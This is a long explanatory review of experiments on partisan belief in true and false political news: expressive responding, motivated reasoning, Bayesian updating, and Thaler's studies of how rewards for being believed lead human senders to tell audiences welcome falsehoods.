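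Schwalbe and colleagues also used this method to reanalyse the ratings from their Trump experiment, counting 3 or more as "true". With these formulas, partisan bias minus truth sensitivity equals z(FA<sub>concordant</sub>) − z(H<sub>discordant</sub>), which is positive when people accept welcome falsehoods more often than unwelcome truths. Partisan bias was 0.70 and truth sensitivity 0.34, so people still accepted welcome falsehoods more often. Their result therefore doesn't depend on treating the five points of the scale as evenly spaced.

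### Welcome falsehoods against unwelcome truths

At first sight, a more recent experiment suggests that truth counts for more than party agreement. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025), 216 liberals and conservatives rated twelve political headlines from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). True headlines that went against their views averaged 3.93, and false headlines that suited their views averaged 3.23.

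But about two-thirds of the participants saw a fact-checker's warning on every false headline. The warning came from either a "Blue" fact-checker, which participants knew leaned liberal, or a "Red" one, which leaned conservative. Among the remaining 76 people, who saw no warnings, the order was reversed, with welcome falsehoods averaging 4.24 and unwelcome truths 3.86. Lee and colleagues didn't test this difference, and with so few people it could be due to chance.

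The table compares the two experiments, using the distance from the bottom to the top of each scale as 100%:

| Headlines | Unwelcome truth | Welcome falsehood | Lead of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| About Trump, invented falsehoods and no outlets | 2.32 out of 5 | 2.96 out of 5 | +16% |
| Mixed politics, no warnings | 3.86 out of 7 | 4.24 out of 7 | +6% |
| Mixed politics, warnings on false items | 3.96 out of 7 | 2.73 out of 7 | −21% |

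In the Trump experiment, the researchers had invented every falsehood, so participants had only the claim itself to judge by. Lee and colleagues took their false headlines from fact-checking websites and their true ones from outlets such as CNN and Fox News. All the headlines were at least ten months old, and some participants may have remembered how the stories turned out. Lee and colleagues also chose headlines with a clear party slant, which probably strengthened the effect of party.

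Other designs also suggest that party outweighs truth mainly when people have little other information to judge by, though no experiment here varied their knowledge directly. Thaler's participants, who had already used their knowledge to make a guess, rated welcome false messages 11 percentage points above unwelcome true ones. Party barely mattered in Angelucci and Prat's quiz on the month's biggest stories, where people had the most knowledge to draw on.

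The warnings can change the order. They cut the average rating of welcome falsehoods from 4.24 to about 2.7, and it made little difference whether the fact-checker leaned towards the participant's side.

### Left and right

Whether one side is more biased is a separate question from whether it believes more falsehoods. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) pooled earlier experiments and found almost no difference in bias between liberals and conservatives. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives.

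Equal bias can still lead to unequal errors if the news itself is lopsided. Garrett and Bond, in *Susceptibility of conservatives to political misperceptions*, studied this with the stories that people were actually sharing. Every two weeks from January to June 2019, they identified ten true and ten false political stories with high engagement on social media. A panel of 1,204 Americans then judged short statements based on them, up to 240 per person. A separate group rated which side each statement favoured:

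| | Favoured liberals | Favoured conservatives | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| False statements | 23% | 46% | 31% |

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose liberals and conservatives both accept 70% of statements that favour their side, 40% of those that favour the other side and 55% of neutral ones, regardless of whether the statements are true. With this mix, liberals would accept 63% of true statements and 52% of false ones, while conservatives would accept 47% of true statements and 58% of false ones. Liberals would seem to have some discernment and conservatives negative discernment, even though both groups judged statements in the same way.

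Participants' ability to tell true from false depended on which statements favoured their side. Garrett and Bond scored this ability on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They estimate that an average person's score rises from 0.63 to 0.77 when the share of true statements favouring their side goes from 10% to 90%. The same increase among false statements lowers the score from 0.71 to 0.60.

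Conservatives did worse than liberals overall, and the mix of statements explained only part of the difference. They were also more likely to call statements true in general. In an example from Ohio State University's *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021), 41% of Republicans said the false claim that Hillary Clinton had colluded with Russia over uranium was "definitely true", while only 18% said the same of a true statement about overcrowding in Texas migrant facilities. The data cover six months under a Republican president, when accurate reports of government failings would tend to favour Democrats, so the mix might look different at another time.

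Other research also finds that Democrats and Republicans differ in discernment. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a 2024 meta-analysis, reports that Republicans were worse than Democrats at telling true news from false and slightly more inclined to call news true. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* (2023) reports that Democrats were slightly more inclined than Republicans to answer "false", even on a politically balanced set of headlines.

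The evidence that Trump's supporters and opponents differ in partisan bias is weaker. In the Trump experiment's validation sample, both groups believed welcome falsehoods more than unwelcome truths, by the same 0.46 standard deviations. Supporters showed more bias than opponents in what they would share (0.52, compared with 0.38).

Lee and colleagues found a bigger contrast. Conservatives rated headlines that favoured their side 1.72 points above those that didn't, while the gap for liberals was 0.84. But differences between the headlines could explain this. If those that favoured conservatives were more plausible by 0.44 points, that would widen the conservatives' gap and narrow the liberals' by that amount, and both sides would have the same underlying bias of 1.28 points. Ratings from people with no political leaning would help to test this explanation, but the experiment included only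 liberals and conservatives.

Even bias and supply are not entirely separate. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* (2023) points out that publishers of false news respond to what people want to read. If they write more for conservatives because conservatives are a more willing audience, adjusting for the supply of false stories also removes part of the difference between the two sides.

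## Why partisans rate the same news differently

Researchers have four main explanations for why a Republican might rate a headline 4 out of 5 when a Democrat rates it 2.

Two partisans who rate the same headline differently may privately agree, with at least one of them giving the answer that helps their side. This is called expressive responding, or "partisan cheerleading". They may sincerely disagree because each wants their own side to be right and judges the story accordingly, which is motivated reasoning. They may also disagree without wanting their side to be right, because they started with different beliefs about the politicians and outlets involved and reasoned correctly from those beliefs. Or each may have given the first answer that came to mind without thinking for long.

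The explanations differ in what they predict would close the gap:

| Explanation | What should shrink the party gap | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive responding | A reason to be honest, even if it comes after people have made up their minds | More time to think |
| Motivated reasoning | Removing people's stake in the answer before they read the story | A reason to be honest that comes after they have made up their minds |
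| Different earlier beliefs | Giving both sides the same background information | Payment, or the order in which information arrives |
| Inattention | More time and effort | A reason to be honest that comes too late for more thought |

All four explanations can be true of the same person. Inattention can't explain the partisan difference without one of the others, because careless people's mistakes favour a party only if their first reactions already do.

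### Paying people to be right

If partisans misreport what they believe, paying them for correct answers should make them more honest. Rathje and colleagues (2023) tested this in four experiments with 3,364 Americans, reported in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*. Participants judged headlines on which the parties were known to disagree, half of them true. Some could earn a dollar for getting 15 of 16 right, or 50 cents for 13, based on fact-checkers' verdicts.

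In the first experiment, participants judged eight headlines that suited their party and eight that didn't. On average, unpaid participants called 1.91 more headlines true in the first group than in the second. Among paid participants, the difference was 1.31, or 31% smaller. Most of the change came from true headlines that suited the other party. Unpaid participants called 38% of those true, while paid participants called 52% true. Across all four experiments, payment raised belief in each of the eight true headlines but did not significantly lower belief in any of the false ones.

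One true headline said that Facebook had removed Trump ads with symbols once used by Nazis. A Republican who called it false may have remembered the event and refused to concede the point, or may not have tried to remember without a dollar at stake. Payment would raise stated belief in the headline either way, so an increase does not show that partisans know the truth and hide it. Paid participants spent slightly longer on each headline, which fits the idea that payment made them try harder.

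Participants may also have answered as they thought a fact-checker would. Most saw the name of the outlet, and a Republican who distrusts the Associated Press can still guess that fact-checkers trust it. The third experiment removed the outlets' names for some participants. The effects looked smaller when the names were removed, but the experiment had too little statistical power to show whether the difference was real.

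In the fourth experiment, some participants were offered no money but read a short text saying that most people value accuracy and that sharing false content hurts one's reputation. Belief in the other side's true news was 44% in this group, compared with 35% without any encouragement and 49% with payment. Rathje and colleagues take this as evidence that people were not just guessing what fact-checkers believe, since guessing would have earned them nothing. But the text also promised feedback on their accuracy, which could have given them a reason to match the fact-checkers.

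Neither main reading easily explains why payment had no clear effect on belief in false news. If partisans were cheering, they should have overstated their belief in falsehoods that suited them, and payment should have reduced this. If payment made them think harder, they should have recognized some of the falsehoods. The second experiment also produced a puzzling result. Paying some participants to predict which posts their own party would like made them worse at telling true from false, but it didn't increase their partisan bias.

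### How much of the gap is cheering

Matthew Graham reanalysed 44 American studies that tried to reduce expressive responding. According to PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, the treatments reduced measured partisan bias by about 25% across 242 questions. The average gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers fell from about 19% of the response scale to 14%. Payment reduced the gap by about a third, while asking respondents to be honest had a much smaller effect.

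Cheering could account for more than a quarter of the gap, because some treatments may be too weak to stop it. It could also account for less, because payment may change how people think as well as what they admit. People often build an answer on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A Republican asked about the economy under a Democratic president may think first of the president's failings. Graham calls this "congenial inference". Payment may prompt the same person to recall that local firms are hiring. Both cheering and congenial inference should be more common among strong partisans and educated people, but Graham found no evidence of either pattern.

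The clearest evidence of insincere answers comes from Schaffner and Luks (2018), who showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which was larger. Trump had claimed that his was, but the photographs plainly showed otherwise. About 15% of Republicans picked Trump's crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. If the 4% reflects carelessness, roughly 11% of Republicans knowingly gave the wrong answer to support Trump. This method works only when nobody could honestly hold the belief, which is seldom true of a headline.

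Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025) used false news to test for cheering in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*. They invented pairs of "decoy" falsehoods, one critical of Democrats and a matching one critical of Republicans, and surveyed the same panel eight times during and after the 2020 election. Nobody could have seen a decoy before, so if many partisans claimed to have seen only the one that hurt the other side, they were probably cheering. People responded to the two kinds similarly, and the researchers conclude that cheering, or expressive responding, is relatively rare. Partisan bias rose modestly as the election approached. It quickly fell again afterwards, according to *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, an account from CCPP, the research centre that Nisbet directs.

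This result also counts against strong motivated reasoning, since people who want to believe the worst of the other side should find the decoys about that side more credible. It is hard to reconcile with Schwalbe and colleagues' experiment, in which participants rated invented headlines about Trump much higher when the headlines suited their views. Trump may provoke stronger feelings than the decoys did.

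Most people who say that fraud decided the 2020 election also seem to believe it. Fahey (2022) found that encouraging Republicans and independents to be accurate did not make them less likely to endorse such claims. Graham and Yair (2023) also found limited evidence of expressive responding, but only about half of those who endorsed the claim were confident it was true. The rest were guessing that it was probably true.

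Partisans' views of the economy may be sincere too. After Trump won the 2024 election, Democrats and Republicans swapped positions on how well the economy was doing. According to PsyPost, Graham attributes the partisan gap more to differences in judgement than to exaggeration. People can hardly have learned that much about the economy so quickly, but they could reasonably have expected a new president to change its direction.

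Some researchers see insincere answers as good news for democracy, because people who know the truth can act on it. Malka and Adelman disagree in *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), arguing that someone who says out of loyalty that an election was stolen may also act out of loyalty.

### Two honest readers and one headline

Suppose a news site reports that a Democratic senator took a bribe. Ruth, a Republican, had read about the senator's dealings and already put the chance of a bribe at 50%. Dan, a Democrat, had not read about them and put the chance at 10%. Both want only to know the truth.

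Neither knows the site. Each thinks it equally likely to be careful, in which case its reports are always right, or careless, in which case they are right half the time. The chance that the site reports a bribe is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75 if there was one, and ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = 0.25 if there wasn't. The report is three times as likely if the bribe happened, so Bayes' rule multiplies both readers' odds by three:

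| | Ruth | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bribe, before the report | 50% (odds of 1 to 1) | 10% (1 to 9) |
| Chance of a bribe, after the report | 75% (3 to 1) | 25% (1 to 3) |
| Chance that the site is careful, before | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the site is careful, after | 50% | 17% |

Dan now trusts the site less, because a careful site would report a bribe only if it had happened, and Dan doubts that it did. That also affects how he judges its other stories. If the site next makes a claim that both readers would otherwise consider 50% likely to be true, Ruth will rate it 75% likely and Dan 58%.

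A researcher who saw only the ratings might conclude that both partisans believe what suits their party. Thaler asked for median guesses to avoid this problem.

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most supposed evidence of motivated reasoning about climate change does not distinguish it from distrust of the source. In one study they discuss, a message about the scientific consensus increased belief in human-caused warming among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. Knowledgeable Republicans may have rejected the message because they disliked its conclusion, or they may have already distrusted climate scientists and discounted it in good faith. The difference matters for persuasion because a more trusted messenger would help only if the problem is distrust.

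In Druckman and McGrath's basic model, people who want to be accurate judge a report's quality independently of their prior beliefs about its subject. Dan would fail that test despite following Bayes' rule exactly. Druckman and McGrath accept that slightly more complex Bayesian models allow more kinds of honest disagreement, which makes motivated reasoning even harder to identify.

### What the order of information reveals

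Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, look for a pattern that honest reasoning cannot produce. They build on a formal treatment that Little published earlier. Let *p* be a person's initial belief that a policy is good, and let *l* be how many times likelier a piece of information is if the policy is good than if it is bad. A Bayesian who learns which party endorses the policy and also reads an argument about it will end up at

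logit(final belief) = logit(*p*) + log *l*(endorsement) + log *l*(argument)

The sum is the same whichever piece of information comes first. To allow for motivated reasoning, Little and Nunnari multiply each of the last two terms by an indicator that equals 1 if the person accepts the information and 0 if they ignore or forget it. They assume that people are more likely to accept an argument that favours their party's position, but can filter arguments this way only if they already know that position.

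For example, suppose someone thinks a policy has a 50% chance of being good. An endorsement from their own party doubles the odds that it is good, and an argument against it halves them. A Bayesian ends at 50% in either order. A motivated reasoner who sees the endorsement first may ignore the argument and end at 67%. If they see the argument first, they take it into account before they know that it goes against their party, and they end at 50%.

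But motivated reasoning can also leave no such trace. If wishful thinking raised *p* long before the experiment, the person will respond to new information exactly like someone who reached the same *p* through evidence. Little and Nunnari consider this form of motivated reasoning nearly impossible to detect with any design.

In their first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans evaluated six real ballot propositions, including one to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposition had supporters and opponents among politicians in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show either two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents or the reverse. Participants also read one reason for or against the proposition, with the order randomised.

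The results included several patterns that researchers often take as signs of motivated reasoning. People rated reasons about 10 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale when the reasons matched their existing opinion. They were also about 12 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a proposition when they learned that their own party, rather than the other party, supported it. But this effect was no larger when the endorsement came first. The estimated difference was −0.8 percentage points, and a difference much above +1 would be hard to reconcile with the data. Participants also showed no clear tendency to better remember reasons that suited their party.

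The second experiment left out political party and told another 1,500 people to argue for or against three propositions, with a bonus for persuasive arguments. Participants read four pieces of information on each proposition. Some learned which side they would argue before reading, and others learned afterwards. Those who learned afterwards were about 7 points more favourable to a proposition if they had argued for it than if they had argued against it. The difference was nearly 12 points among those who learned their side before reading.

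Further analyses suggest that people gave more weight to information they could use. Among those who knew their side, the two groups' opinions diverged as they read, and this accounted for about half of the order effect. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing triggers motivated reasoning more than partisanship does. If so, politicians and activists may be more prone to it than ordinary voters.

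The lack of an order effect in the first experiment is good evidence that party labels don't automatically distort how people read an argument, but weaker evidence about partisan news. The propositions had no strong party associations, so participants may not have cared much which side was right. They also read only one short reason, and could easily have reconsidered it when the endorsement appeared on the next screen. Little and Nunnari's test relies on people not fully doing this. The second experiment used four pieces of information, so arguing wasn't the only difference from the first. Both experiments measured support for policies, whereas participants in headline studies judge whether a claim is true.

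Little and Nunnari also discuss experiments that use artificial messages, where the rules imply a correct way to update beliefs. They call Thaler's experiment "a particularly sharp example" and don't dispute that participants trusted the messages they wanted to believe. But they object that such designs are unrealistic, because political information seldom comes with a known chance of being right or tells people whether the truth is above or below their own guess. They mention research suggesting that motivated reasoning is more common when people are confused. That could help reconcile the two results, since Thaler's participants had no information to help them judge a message, while voters reading about a ballot proposition had an argument to consider.

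### Thinking too little

Pennycook and Rand argued in 2019 that people who fall for false political news are "lazy, not biased". *Beyond “fake news”* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021) summarises and extends that research. Kahan has developed the opposing view that people use their reasoning skills to protect their political commitments, which implies that better reasoners should be more willing to believe falsehoods that suit their side. But Pennycook and Rand found that people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test believed fewer false headlines, whichever side the headlines suited. In a 2020 experiment with Bago, they put people under time pressure and gave them a distracting mental task, and belief in false headlines rose, again regardless of party.

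Ross and colleagues worried that fabricated stories might be too blatant to leave room for motivated reasoning, so they added "hyperpartisan" headlines, which described real events in a slanted way. One reported that Trump had said "stupid things" on Fox but did not specify them. The study included 1,973 Americans, and those in the accuracy condition judged whether each of 30 headlines described a real event "in an accurate and unbiased way". People with higher test scores were no more likely to accept false or slanted headlines that suited their party, and in most cases they were better at telling true headlines from the rest.

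This is good evidence that thinking improves discernment, but it doesn't explain why the two parties disagree. If reflection lowers belief in welcome and unwelcome falsehoods equally, the party gap stays the same. That is roughly what happened when Gawronski and colleagues gave people more time.

An experiment on the Cognitive Reflection Test itself supports Kahan's view. Participants took the test and were told that it measured open-mindedness. Some then read that people who accept climate change tend to score higher, and others read that sceptics do. Partisans considered the test more valid when they had read that their own side tends to score higher, and this tendency was strongest among the highest scorers.

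Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, object that reversing the finding makes the news both unwelcome and less consistent with what people already believe, so high scorers may have been responding to the inconsistency.

To avoid this problem, Tappin and colleagues measured what people believed before and after they received new information. In the first study, 501 Americans rated how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. After each rating, they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew would be correct two times in three. Later they rated all the statements again. Someone who starts at 60% and sees TRUE should move to

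(0.6 × ⅔) / (0.6 × ⅔ + 0.4 × ⅓) = 75%

If they see FALSE, they should drop to 43%. People with higher test scores ended up closer to these Bayesian answers. Low scorers moved too little after welcome messages and too far after unwelcome ones. High scorers moved further after welcome messages and less far after unwelcome ones, which made them more accurate, even though the pattern resembles the bias that Kahan predicts. A second study, which measured how informative people thought the messages were, also linked higher scores to more accurate updating.

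These studies take people's starting beliefs as given, so they would not detect any wishful thinking that had already shaped them. They do show why it matters whether researchers measure beliefs or ratings of the news. Tappin and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. These women criticised the research more than other people did, yet they substantially raised their estimates of their own risk of the disease. A partisan who gives an unwelcome headline a low rating may likewise believe it more than before.

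In *Sorting fact from fiction in a complex world*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues studied both kinds of judgement in Austria, Germany and the UK. Their quiz had 16 news items, mostly on immigration, climate change, inequality and science. The researchers classified participants by their opinions on each topic instead of by party. After answering, participants saw the items again with a hint that was usually right, and could change their answers.

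People with more education or higher scores on an intelligence test were better at telling true news from false, even when the correct answer went against their opinions. Cefala and colleagues also found that people were more likely to be right when the truth suited their opinions than when it didn't. This difference was about as large as the gap in accuracy between people at the very top on both education and intelligence and people at the very bottom. Overall, education and intelligence did not reduce the effect of opinion. On science, which included conspiracy theories and public health, more educated people were more likely to follow their opinions, much as Kahan would expect.

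Cefala and colleagues also found that people changed their answers more readily when the hint suited their opinion. They infer that people discount unwelcome news, and that one-sided exposure to news can't be the whole explanation. But a Bayesian could show the same pattern if the survey records only "true" or "false" answers. Suppose the hint is right two times in three. Someone who is 45% sure that a welcome claim is true answers "false", and a hint of "true" raises their confidence to 62%, so they switch. Someone who is 75% sure of such a claim answers "true", and a hint of "false" lowers their confidence only to 60%, so they don't switch. Recording how sure people are, as Tappin and colleagues did, would avoid this ambiguity.

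### Telling the four explanations apart

Graham counts only four of 44 studies that combine different kinds of technique for getting partisans to answer honestly, so differences between studies' results could come from the topic, the date or the sample rather than the technique. A better test would use several techniques on the same headlines.

Researchers could separate a payment's effect on cheering from its effect on thinking by changing when they tell people about it. Khanna and Sood (2018) told people about the money only after they had read the question. By then, people have probably formed a view, so a smaller party gap would suggest that they had been ready to misreport it. This only works for the first question, because participants will expect to be paid for the later ones. They might also think again once they hear about the money, so a short time limit would help.

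Giving respondents extra time without paying them would test whether inattention explains the gap between the parties. If everyone became more accurate but the parties stayed just as far apart, inattention would not explain the gap.

Researchers could account for earlier beliefs by asking people how likely they think an event is and how far they trust the outlet, then calculating what a Bayesian with those beliefs would conclude. Ruth's and Dan's ratings would match this calculation despite being 50 points apart. If people's ratings favoured their own party more than their reported beliefs implied, something else would have to be responsible.

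That would still not prove motivated reasoning, since people may report their earlier beliefs inaccurately. Merola says in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars now agree the motive has to be randomly varied. Researchers can't randomly assign people a party, but they can assign them a side to argue, as Little and Nunnari did. To apply this to news, researchers could have everyone read the same reports about a politician. Half would learn beforehand whether they had to defend or attack that politician, and half would learn afterwards. If the first group gave more credence to reports that helped their case than the second group did, it would show that a motive can change how people judge news. Also paying participants for accuracy would show whether they believed their own ratings.

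## Whether misperception spreads disinformation

If partisans are quick to believe news that suits their side, people who want to be believed have a reason to supply it. Someone may knowingly send a false story because the audience will like it, which makes it disinformation. Others may pass the story on because they believe it, or because they never considered whether it was true. If readers judged news better, liars would have less to gain and fewer people would believe false stories, but this wouldn't help when people share stories without considering whether they are true.

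### Why a sender who values honesty may lie

Thaler (2023), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, models the liar's choice as a game between a sender and a receiver. The sender learns a political fact, such as whether crime has risen, and tells the receiver either that it has or that it hasn't. The receiver then states the chance, *a*, that the message is truthful, and does best by answering honestly. The sender's payoffs are

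Payoff from a true message = γ*a* + τ

Payoff from a false message = γ*a*

Here τ is how much the sender values honesty and γ is how much they value being believed.

When receivers are unbiased, honesty can be an equilibrium. If senders always tell the truth, receivers rate every message as certainly true, so a sender who lies gives up τ and gains nothing.

Now suppose the receiver would like to believe that crime has risen, and let λ be the strength of that wish. A receiver who expects honesty still gives the welcome message a rating of 1, but gives the unwelcome one only 1 − λ/2. If crime has not risen, an honest sender gets γ(1 − λ/2) + τ and a liar gets γ. Lying therefore pays when

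γλ/2 > τ

The sender lies when they value the extra credibility more than honesty. They are not tempted to lie when the message the audience wants to hear is true.

The sender has to guess λ, and receivers may think they are less biased than senders believe. Thaler illustrates this with figures from the first experiment, in which senders act as if λ is 0.30 and receivers act as if it is 0.114. If a sender has a τ of 1 and a γ of 10, the sender expects to earn 10 × 0.85 + 1 = 9.5 from the unwelcome truth and 10 from the welcome lie, and therefore lies. The receiver thinks the truth would earn the sender 10 × 0.943 + 1 = 10.43, and therefore expects the truth and trusts the message. With these values of λ, senders can lie to trusting receivers whenever γ is between about 7 and 17 times τ.

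### Paying senders to be believed

Thaler tested the model in September 2021 with 750 Americans who regularly used social media, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. One question gave the rate of violent felonies among US citizens in Texas, 213 per 100,000, and asked whether the rate among undocumented immigrants was higher or lower. Receivers first stated how likely they thought each answer was. Senders saw the correct answer and chose whether to send the receiver "greater than" or "less than". They made this choice eleven times per question, once for each belief the receiver might have stated, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In some rounds, senders also knew the receiver's party.

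Some senders earned points equal to the receiver's rating of their truthfulness, while others earned nothing for their messages. Receivers knew whether their rating earned the sender points. Ten participants drawn at random would win either $10 or $100, and more points meant a better chance of winning $100.

Senders lied more often when they were paid for being rated truthful. Unpaid senders chose the false message 21% of the time, and payment raised this by 7.3 percentage points, or 34%. The increase was 10.7 points when the falsehood suited the receiver's party. Payment also reduced the share of senders who never lied from 43% to 21%.

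Paid senders were also 7.1 points more likely to lie when the falsehood suited the receiver's party than when the truth did (standard error 3.2). This comparison holds the receiver's stated belief constant, so the gap doesn't just reflect senders using party to guess what the receiver already thought. The receiver's party made almost no difference to unpaid senders, who lied more often when the falsehood suited their own party.

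Paid senders catered to receivers' beliefs as well as their party. They were about 25 points more likely to lie to a receiver who was certain of the wrong answer than to one who was certain of the right answer. The effect of party was about as large as that of a 29-point difference in the receiver's belief. Someone who tells people what they already think will therefore spread falsehoods to a misinformed audience, even one with no partisan wishes.

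Receivers did not allow for any of this, although they had tried the sender's role in a practice round. They rated paid senders 0.3 points higher than unpaid ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did take the sender's party into account, rating messages from their own party 6 points higher. That was partly justified, because senders lied to their own side 23% of the time and to the other side 28%.

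Senders misjudged receivers too, by overestimating their partisanship. They expected people with no prior leaning on a question to rate welcome messages 30 points above unwelcome ones. The actual gap among receivers with paid senders was 11.4 points, and part of it came from differences in what receivers already believed. Some of the lies were therefore based on this overestimate.

Thaler (2025) describes the payments as having "backfired". This result matters for social media companies, which often reward users for being well rated. Facebook, for example, had begun giving users a credibility score by 2018. But Thaler's receivers had no way to check a message, and they rated it before learning the answer. A score based on later fact-checks would penalize the lies that earned senders money in this experiment. The type of reward also seems to matter. Thaler paid a third group of senders for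 being judged more truthful overall than a rival, and this had no significant effect on how often they lied, though the estimate is imprecise.

Other research suggests that people who want to persuade others often prefer to tell the truth. In the experiments in *Why Don't People Lie More* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia 2025), senders recorded true and false video messages about news events. Most senders who had to persuade someone told the truth even when they had a financial incentive to lie. They believed, wrongly, that receivers would find their true messages more convincing. When senders did not have to persuade anyone, most followed the incentive.

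These results are compatible with Thaler's. A person recording a video may worry about looking dishonest, while Thaler's senders only had to pick a sentence. His senders also often knew the receiver's party, which gave them a reason to think a lie would be more believable. Even so, paid senders told the truth about 70% of the time.

### Betting on partisan bias

The first experiment leaves some doubt about why paid senders catered to receivers' party. Senders may have expected motivated reasoning, or they may have thought that receivers were on guard against lies that hurt their party and so would trust favourable messages more.

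Thaler removed this possibility in an experiment in May and June 2021. Fifty receivers gave median guesses, as in Thaler's earlier work. A computer then showed them a true and a false message, and they said which was more likely to be true or that both were equally likely. The 500 senders learned the correct answer and chose one of the two messages. Paid senders earned the most by choosing the message that the receiver had found more believable. These choices did not affect what receivers saw, so senders were betting on the receiver's answer without deceiving anyone.

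Each question used a guess that at least one Democrat and one Republican had given, so senders could face receivers from different parties who had made the same guess. Paid senders were 14.5 percentage points more likely to choose the false message when the false message suited the receiver's party than when the true message did (standard error 4.5). Unpaid senders again showed no such pattern. Payment raised the overall share of false choices by about 8 percentage points.

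This is cleaner evidence that people expect partisans to be biased, but weaker evidence of how often people would deceive someone. A person may bet that a Republican will believe a falsehood about immigrants and still be unwilling to tell that falsehood. The bets were also more accurate than the predictions in the first experiment. Senders expected receivers to find the welcome message more believable 42% of the time, and receivers did so 38% of the time. For the unwelcome message, senders expected 30% and the actual figure was 29%.

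In four further rounds, all senders were paid for believable messages and could buy information about the receiver. Accepting a slightly lower payoff guaranteed that they could choose one message for a Democrat and another for a Republican, instead of having a 50% chance of doing so. Between 56% and 63% of senders paid for this on each political question, compared with fewer than half on neutral questions. Senders who paid chose false messages 41% of the time, compared with 30% for those who didn't.

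Learning the receiver's party made paid senders less truthful. In the earlier rounds, where Thaler randomly decided who learned it, paid senders who did were 6.5 points more likely to choose a false message. The random assignment matters because people who are readier to choose falsehoods may also be keener to buy the information.

### Passing on what one believes

Most people who share news have not been told whether it is true, so what they believe may affect what they spread. t'Serstevens, Piccillo and Grigoriev (2022), in *Fake news zealots*, studied this with a task modelled on Twitter. In July 2020, 121 people in the UK saw 32 tweets about American politics and could ignore, like, retweet or comment on each. They then saw the tweets again and earned money for correctly classifying them as true, misleading or fake.

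The true tweets came from outlets such as Reuters and Bloomberg. The researchers rewrote some of them to be slanted or false. For example, one true tweet reported that India had banned exports of a malaria drug that Trump had praised. In a false version, India had banned exports to the US because Trump had praised the drug.

| Type of tweet | Rated true | Drew a reaction |
|---|---|---|
| True | 49% | 38% |
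| Misleading | 42% | 40% |
| False | 24% | 52% |

Participants believed the false tweets least and reacted to them most. But they were more likely to react to any type of tweet if they thought it was true, and this effect of belief was stronger for false tweets. t'Serstevens and colleagues call this especially strong tendency to react to falsehoods people believe activist behaviour, and they report the same pattern in data from an earlier experiment by Pennycook and Rand.

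The percentages in the table imply that only five of the 32 tweets were outright false, so a few provocative tweets could have produced the high reaction rate. The difference between false and true tweets was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the appeal of each tweet, although the stronger effect of belief remained. They also counted any like, retweet or comment as a reaction, so someone who replied that a tweet was nonsense would count the same as someone who retweeted it.

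*The Campaign Disinformation Divide* reports a similar pattern from a much larger study of the UK's 2019 general election. In two surveys with 4,018 responses, people judged 24 campaign statements. Sixteen were falsehoods fact-checkers had debunked, four were falsehoods the researchers had invented, and four were true. In the second survey, people also rated how willing they would be to share each statement, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("yes, definitely").

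People who got more of their campaign news from professional outlets were better at telling true statements from false ones. People who relied more on social media were worse at it, and the heaviest users believed false statements as much as true ones. But using Twitter for news was associated with better discernment, and reading tabloid newspapers with worse discernment.

The differences in sharing were in the same direction but much smaller. They disappeared once the researchers accounted for how accurate people thought each statement was. This fits the idea that news sources affect sharing by affecting belief. But the study cannot show that social media caused poor judgement, since people who are less interested in politics may prefer to get their news there.

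Each extra point of belief on a five-point scale was associated with about 0.2 points more willingness to share. Someone who thought a statement was definitely true would therefore be only about 0.8 points more willing to share it than someone who thought it was definitely false, so belief matters but leaves a lot of sharing unexplained.

The association between belief and willingness to share was stronger for false statements than for true ones, by 0.07 points of willingness for each point of belief. But the second survey included only two true statements, and they may have been unusually dull. False stories also tend to be more surprising or alarming, so people who believe them may have more reason to share them.

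In a 2026 study of Chinese readers, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, participants were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had misjudged whether it was true. But they judged each claim before saying whether they would share it, which may have made them consider accuracy more than they would online.

People also share falsehoods for reasons other than belief. Perach (2023), in *Why do people share political information and misinformation online*, sorts the motives people report into groups including activism, attacking or manipulating others, entertainment, self-expression and fighting false information. Someone who shares a false story to mock or refute it spreads it without believing it.

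### Sharing without considering accuracy

In a survey experiment with 1,015 people, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2019) found that participants rated true headlines as much more accurate than false ones, but their willingness to share headlines did not follow those ratings closely. Gawronski's experiments, described earlier, had similar results. Pennycook and colleagues argue that many people can spot poor-quality news but don't think about accuracy on social media. If so, reminding people to think about accuracy should improve what they share, even if the reminder teaches them nothing. In an experiment on Twitter, the researchers messaged 5,482 users who had shared news from misleading sites, and those subtly prompted to think about accuracy went on to share better-quality news.

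Another possible explanation is dislike of the other party. People who dislike it more also share more false news, perhaps because they care more about hurting it than about being accurate. In *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, Calianos, Seo and colleagues tested both explanations in May 2021. Their main analysis covers 785 Democrats and Republicans who used Facebook or Twitter and said they would share political news.

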